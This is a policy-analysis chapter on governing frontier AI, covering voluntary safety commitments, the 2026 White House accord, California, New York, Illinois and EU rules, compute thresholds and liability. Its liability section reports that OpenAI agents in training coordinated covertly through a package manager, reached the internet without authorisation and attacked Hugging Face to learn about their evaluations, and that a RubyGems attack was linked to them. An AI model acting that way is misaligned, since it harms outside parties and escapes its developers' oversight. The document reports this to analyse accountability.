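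Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws was second-lowest, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since listing capabilities is also advertising. OpenAI did not get the point for reporting limitations.

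A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have done the work without publishing it. It is sensible for companies to keep some security work private. Several of the companies that scored zero also do not mainly develop models and have few weights to protect. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, many of them because they make no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. Some promises, such as the one to "advance privacy", were too vague to test properly, and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

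The study is therefore a better measure of how well the public could verify the promises than of how well companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a specific goal, state what evidence would show a company has met it, and require a public report, for example after six months.

Frontier safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, but they have not scored well either. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the weakness was not due to a lack of technical knowledge. The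 grades cover only what the documents promise, and a company could be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

### Anthropic's changed commitments

Anthropic has probably emphasized its safety promises more than any other developer, so its record is a useful test. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did.

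In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Thomas quotes its explanation that, with AI advancing so rapidly, it did not feel "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a reasonable argument, because the public may be worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. But outsiders would most want a promise to pause when the race is close, which is when Anthropic decided it could no longer make one. Thomas argues that competition left the company no choice, and does not blame it.

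That September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were pushing companies into a dangerous race, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf saw this as a reason not to leave the pace of development to people like Amodei.

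On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, an online technology publication, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement appeared, in an offering that raised $81 billion.

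Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt.

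Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders never saw the original November date, will not see when training starts, and have no say in when the safety work is good enough. The most believable evidence for the voluntary promise comes from a document governed by mandatory rules. According to the same article, Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors, so the author accepts that a delay took place.

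Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, modelled the worldwide effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay, so one company can lose much of its lead while the field hardly slows.

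Investors did not punish the company. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

Anthropic has only partly kept some of its other promises. Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes what they have done but finds that the evaluators are not getting everything the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In the November essay, which also outlines legislation for frontier developers, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

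### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government has nevertheless chosen self-regulation for now. On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the leading AI companies and announced that they had agreed to voluntary standards, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's Axios article *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). He told reporters that there had been widespread agreement on "self-regulation", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

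The executives' remarks were more guarded. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The document leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside Trump. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

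Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

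Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it provides for no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The same article still finds the outside audit valuable in principle, because a company's managers should not be the only people who judge whether their controls work. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise calls the accord a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

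Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said that the executives had agreed to grade one another's homework. That would be close to INPO's method, but the four layers do not include it. Each company hires its own auditor and does not have to show the results to its competitors or the public. An auditor that depends on a company for its fees may also hesitate to fail that company.

The accord has become more specific since then. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Outsiders can check these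 promises at least in part, which was not true of many of the 2023 commitments. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses one of its own deadlines faces no penalty.

### A supervised role for the Frontier Model Forum

Thomas proposes making the Frontier Model Forum into something like FINRA, to keep the industry's expertise and add the powers that voluntary arrangements lack. Congress would create a new federal agency and require every developer above certain thresholds, such as computing power or research spending, to join the Forum. The Forum would write the safety rules, but the agency would have the final say, partly because American courts hold that the Constitution does not allow Congress to give a private body unsupervised regulatory power.

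Suppose a member's new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The rules would require a fixed list of further tests before release. If the results were poor, the company would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency might have the power to sue if the Forum did nothing. Minor updates to the tests could take effect at once, as under FINRA's procedure.

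The proposal addresses the objection about competition. A developer that spends two more months on testing loses little if its rivals have to do the same. A statute could also protect the companies from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an agreement to delay products as a conspiracy against customers. The proposal also addresses part of the secrecy problem, because member companies would lend technical staff to the committees that write the audit rules.

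The companies might write rules to suit themselves. FINRA's predecessor had a scandal of this kind in 1994, when researchers found that share dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade artificially high. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. Thomas would give every member company a seat on the Forum's board and add independent directors, whom the agency would have to approve. But FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while the new body would have perhaps a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas expects the smaller number to make supervision easier. It would also make it easier for the companies to agree on lenient rules, so the plan would depend heavily on the agency having enough expertise of its own to recognise weak rules.

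An American body would also have no authority over developers in China. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind those of American companies. Members could therefore still argue, as Anthropic did in February 2026, that strict rules help a rival, although the rival would be further behind. The plan also needs an act of Congress. Thomas thinks both sides could accept one, because companies would get uniform national rules that they help to write, and safety advocates would get enforceable rules.

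## Mandatory obligations and how they work

Congress has not passed the kind of law that Thomas's plan would need, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI. These laws differ mainly in how much they require. Some do little more than make companies publish a safety policy and follow it, while the EU's law allows officials to order a model off the market.

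### Five kinds of obligation

The main kinds of obligation, from weakest to strongest, are disclosure, required processes, outside audits, performance standards, and licensing or a power to block. The stronger kinds leave a company less discretion and generally require the regulator to know more.

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information or send it to the government. The developer in the hospital example might have to publish its tests of whether the model can write malware. To write such a rule, a regulator only has to know what to ask for. The regulator can easily check that a document appeared on time, but checking that it is true is much harder. That usually takes evidence from inside the company, so disclosure laws often protect whistleblowers.

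A required process obliges the company to take certain steps, such as testing a model before every release and recording why it found the results acceptable. The regulator has to know what steps a careful company would take, but not what results they should produce, so a company can take every step and still release a dangerous model. The regulator enforces the rule by inspecting records and interviewing staff.

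Under an audit rule, an independent auditor checks the company. The regulator then needs fewer technical experts, but it must be able to tell a good auditor from a bad one and decide what the auditor should check. An audit of whether a company followed its own safety policy reveals little if the policy is weak.

A performance standard sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. For example, a model might have to refuse 99.9% of the malware requests in a government test. The regulator must know how to measure the danger and how much of it to accept. Both are difficult for general-purpose models, whose test results are a poor guide to how they behave in use.

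A power to block is slightly weaker than licensing, since the company can go ahead unless the regulator intervenes. In both cases officials have to judge a particular model, often quickly, and they can do harm by letting a dangerous model through or by keeping a useful one from the public.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

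National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) counts six main duties. Under the statute's wording, three of them apply to every frontier developer:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
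- tell safety staff about their rights as whistleblowers.

The other three apply only to large developers:

- publish a frontier safety framework and follow it;
- send the Office a summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and retaliation against safety staff who report dangers.

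"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Because a human criminal directed the hospital attack, it would probably not qualify, even if the same criminal had attacked hundreds of hospitals.

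SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its strongest provision requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in February 2026, and it did not forbid the change.

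Only the state's attorney general can sue over these safety duties, so members of the public who suffer harm cannot sue under these provisions, although employees can sue over retaliation. Only large developers face the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, which is about the smallest company that can face the penalty.

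Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the law is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of them, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, but both will be anonymised.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the amendments replaced much of the original text with language from California's law.

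New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and in creating an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to monitor compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can write rules to carry out the act, a broad power that California's agency lacks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

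Illinois adopted a similar law on 6 July 2026 and added a yearly outside audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The maximum fines are the same as New York's.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

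The auditor checks compliance, including whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough or whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. The requirement resembles licensing, except that the agency collects information and fees without assessing the model. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

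Since neither act is yet in force, neither state can have taken enforcement action under it.

### Who may audit an AI company

An audit requirement depends on competent, independent auditors. California addressed auditors' competence and independence in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to have an audit.

AB 1405 sets minimum rules for everyone who audits AI systems' compliance with California law. From 2029, they must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before auditing. According to Mondaq, auditors must list their qualifications and procedures and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

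SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organization. To earn it, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. A company's decision to have such an audit can count as evidence if someone sues the company.

Newsom then moved up some of the deadlines by executive order, and the agency must publish its criteria for the higher grade by May 2027. The order also asked experts to consider whether these organizations should work inside frontier developers, and whether frontier models should have a government-verified "kill switch".

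A voluntary review at Anthropic gives some idea of what outside reviewers can achieve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company let METR, a research nonprofit, examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which outsiders could hardly have established on their own. But Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check.

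### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Developers must document how they built a model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These developers must test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

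Because the Act requires developers to reduce risk, the Commission can judge more than their paperwork, although the Act sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce risks. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, but developers do not need approval before release.

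Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than the penalties in the American states.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Strongest obligation on developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Required process, which the company designs | $1 million per violation |
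| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Required process, which the company designs | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act | Takes effect in January 2027, main duties in 2028 | Yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Order to restrict or withdraw a model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The European Commission's AI Office has held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025. The Commission regards these talks as "a first tool of choice" and expected to continue them, and perhaps hold more, after its powers to fine took effect.

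Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent for enforcing the AI Act. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. At that pace, an investigation of an AI developer that began in autumn 2026 would lead to a fine in late 2028, after several more generations of models had been released.

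### Stronger proposals

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. This was a kind of performance standard, and the courts would have had to settle its exact level. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 followed a year later, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the milder successor. New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026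 amendments to the RAISE Act removed it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would adopt most of the duties in the state laws and require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor. The first audit would be due within a year, with further audits every six months.

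Unlike auditors in Illinois, these auditors would also assess whether the company's precautions were adequate to deal with catastrophic risks. A federal official could order an extra audit after an incident. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

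Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026 goes further still. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, evaluators working inside companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before proceeding. Under these thresholds, the government could stop a model's training as well as its release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

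Such a law would require officials to judge, while a model is still in training, which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards match them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the outline's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some critics think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

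### The case for binding rules

Binding rules can ease the competitive pressure that undermines voluntary promises, because rivals have to follow the same rules. This works only if the law covers those rivals and can be enforced against them. The RAISE Act covers any developer that makes a frontier model available in New York, including a foreign one, but New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

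A regulator can also act before anyone is hurt, which matters most when the harm would be irreversible or too large for the company to pay for. But a rule has this advantage only if it applies early enough. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer need not report the theft as one until someone is hurt, when a warning would be least useful. The Great American AI Act draft corrects this by not requiring actual harm.

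Some harm would never lead to a lawsuit. Ten million people might each lose a few dollars to fraud that a model made easier, and none of them would find it worthwhile to sue. Other victims may not know that a model was involved. A regulator can still fine a company that broke a rule in such cases.

Companies may benefit from clear rules too. The Institute for Law & AI argues that without a statute, the US government has to deal with frontier models using powers that weren't designed for them and may be legally questionable. A company subject to those powers may get no due process. This is a reason to prefer a law to improvised orders, but not a reason to make that law strict.

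### How a threshold goes out of date

Opponents of binding rules often say that AI changes too quickly for legislation. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a good test of this objection. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

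Under the statute, the total includes operations used for the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model is therefore a frontier model, although neither stage would have been enough alone.

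Now suppose the developer trains a smaller model from scratch on the larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, using 3 × 10^25 operations. The statute does not mention distillation. On a plain reading, only the smaller model's own training counts, so it falls below the threshold even if it is nearly as capable as the larger model. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* identifies distillation and the use of AI-written training data as two reasons the usual way of counting operations has become less reliable.

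Kaplan's disclosure does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, one model above the threshold, even if it never releases that model. Kaplan said that "most" of the released models were below the threshold, which suggests that at least one was not. If so, Anthropic must still publish a framework, follow it and provide a whistleblower channel.

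But most of the duties attach to particular models, and those below the threshold escape them:

- The framework does not have to cover them.
- The company does not have to publish a report when it releases them.
- It does not have to report incidents involving them, although the statute encourages it to.
- It does not have to send the state summaries of the risks from using them internally.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are an exception because they cover catastrophic risk from any foundation model, meaning any general-purpose model, whatever its size. They would therefore protect a safety engineer at Anthropic from retaliation for warning the attorney general that a smaller model could help someone build a biological weapon, even though the company would not have to report on that model. But SB 53 would not protect an engineer at a company that had never started training a model above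 the threshold.

For most of the Claude models released in 2026, California's SB 53 left safety reporting to Anthropic's own policies. New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, so their laws will have the same gap. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have the Act's heavier duties in Europe and almost none in California.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better training methods would gradually reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If methods improved threefold in a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. It would pose the same dangers, but its developer would have no duty to report them.

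A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and many of them would be far behind the frontier by then. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of training compute for Claude models have usually been too high, so forecasts that rely on them may be too high as well.

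Legislators can plan for definitions and thresholds to be updated. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's systemic-risk threshold itself, and can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

Anthropic proposed a different fix in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The lower compute threshold would cover more efficient models, and the financial tests would exempt small companies.

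OpenAI has suggested measuring a model's perplexity instead, which shows how well it predicts text it has not seen. This is a more direct measure of ability than computing power. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining, and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they prepare text differently.

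The objection that rules become obsolete therefore holds for fixed technical definitions. It is weaker against laws that let an agency change the definition, and weaker still against duties that do not depend on a technical definition, such as whistleblower protection for everyone who works on general-purpose models.

### What regulators know, and whom they rely on

Another objection is that officials know too little to make companies safer. Workplace safety offers unusually good evidence against a general version of this claim, because California's inspectors choose some workplaces at random.

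In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous industries with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. The researchers found no measurable damage to employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival.

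Random selection makes this stronger evidence than the studies of Responsible Care, where companies chose whether to join. It shows that inspection backed by penalties can change what companies do, at a cost too small to detect in this sample. But these inspectors could see a missing guard on a saw and knew how to fix it, and injuries were common enough for researchers to count. An inspector at a frontier developer would have to look for a dangerous ability that might not appear in a test, and catastrophes are too rare for researchers to tell whether inspections are preventing them.

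The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of a regulator relying on a company for expertise. Aircraft makers cannot sell a new model without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the agency already had the strongest kind of power. But it did not have enough staff to check everything, and it let employees on Boeing's payroll do much of the certification work on its behalf.

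The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development. Two Boeing pilots misled the FAA officials who decided what airline pilots had to learn, and the manuals did not mention the system. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

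A congressional investigation later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Most of the money went to airlines and the victims' families.

A power to block is therefore only as useful as the information the regulator has. The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation is not always a mistake. It is most dangerous when the people doing the checks depend on the company and the regulator cannot tell whether they have done them well.

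AI audits could easily fail in the same way. An outside auditor is more independent than a Boeing employee, and the rules in Illinois and California exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor has only a few other large developers to work for. The federal draft would help by letting officials license auditors and order extra audits, if the officials knew enough to use those powers.

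Companies can influence the rules as well as the checks. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks take account of industry best practice, which the industry largely defines. Amodei's proposals raise a similar concern, because Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company and would need to change less than a competitor without them. The proposals may still be good, but a legislator would want advice from experts who do not work for any developer.

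### Cost and differing state laws

The existing state laws probably add little cost for the companies that bear most of it. Large developers already publish frameworks and test reports, and they can comply with SB 53 using documents they would have written anyway. New York and Illinois will charge them fees to pay for oversight. An audit every six months would cost more, and a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days could be a large burden, since it would also delay the benefits of later models for users. The workplace study provides little evidence about the burden of such a delay, because its inspectors did not normally keep a company from selling its product.

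Small companies have a better case for objecting when a law covers them, but these laws mostly do not apply to them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a company that only uses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act. The federal draft would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

Companies also object to following a different law in each state. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as adding to an emerging patchwork. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that the three states have essentially created a national framework.

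Crowell & Moring have the better argument about these three laws. The laws define a frontier model and catastrophic risk almost identically, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and has a yearly audit will meet most of the requirements of all three. All three states also allow developers to report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one. The objection would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited, or if several states each insisted on testing a model before release.

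## How liability gives a developer a reason to take care

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new binding rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Bessent and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules.

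The argument that liability makes AI safer has five premises:

1. Developers put risk on other people.
2. Having to pay for harm gives a developer a reason to reduce the risk.
3. Victims can sue and prove their case.
4. Companies can pay what they owe.
5. Companies in fact respond by taking more care.

Premises 1 and 2 are about how liability prevents harm in theory, and premises 3 to 5 are about whether it does so in practice. Prevention is central to the argument because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If liability did not change anyone's behaviour, ordinary accident insurance could compensate victims far more cheaply.

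### The risk that developers put on others

The Hugging Face breach supports premise 1, because OpenAI stood to gain from training its AI agents, while Hugging Face bore part of the risk without having any part in the work. Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports an account of the breach by Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In his account, OpenAI was training the agents by reinforcement learning between May and July 2026, and they found a way to coordinate by using a package manager, a tool for installing software, as a message board. They then reached the internet without authorisation and attacked Hugging Face, looking for information about how OpenAI was evaluating them.

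The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes other incidents. In May 2026 RubyGems, a public software registry, had to pause new sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating.

Developers already bear some of the cost of such incidents, since bad publicity can lose them customers and a court might find them negligent. Premise 1 requires only that a substantial part of the risk falls on other people, which is probably true. Stanciuc notes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. A negligence claim fails if the company took reasonable care.

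Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI. Economists' usual remedy is to make whoever creates a risk bear its cost. For carbon dioxide they generally recommend a tax, because they can estimate how much damage a ton does but can hardly ever trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil thinks a tax on AI would be difficult to set because nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds, but people can more often trace an accident to a particular system and then sue.

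### The standard accident model

Shavell sets out the model that economists use to analyse premise 2. A company spends *x* on precautions, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the harm, *p(x)h*. The best level of care minimises the cost of care plus expected harm, *x + p(x)h*.

Suppose an AI system could cause $2 billion of harm to outsiders in a year. Its developer can choose to take no precautions, basic ones or thorough ones.

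| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $20 million | 2% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Thorough | $45 million | 1% | $20 million | $65 million |

Basic precautions are best. They cost $20 million and reduce expected harm by $60 million, whereas thorough precautions cost another $25 million and reduce it by only $20 million more. But thorough precautions would be worth the extra cost if an accident did more than $2.5 billion of harm.

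The developer compares only its own costs, which depend on the liability rule. The next table assumes that courts regard basic precautions as reasonable care and that a liable developer always pays in full.

| Precautions | Developer's cost with no liability | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |
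| Thorough | $45 million | $45 million | $65 million |

With no liability, the developer takes no precautions, because it would have to pay for them but not for the harm. Concern for its reputation might not change this. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $500 million in lost business, and its expected loss with no precautions is $25 million. Basic precautions would reduce that expected loss by $15 million, to $10 million, but they would cost $20 million, so the developer would still do better without them.

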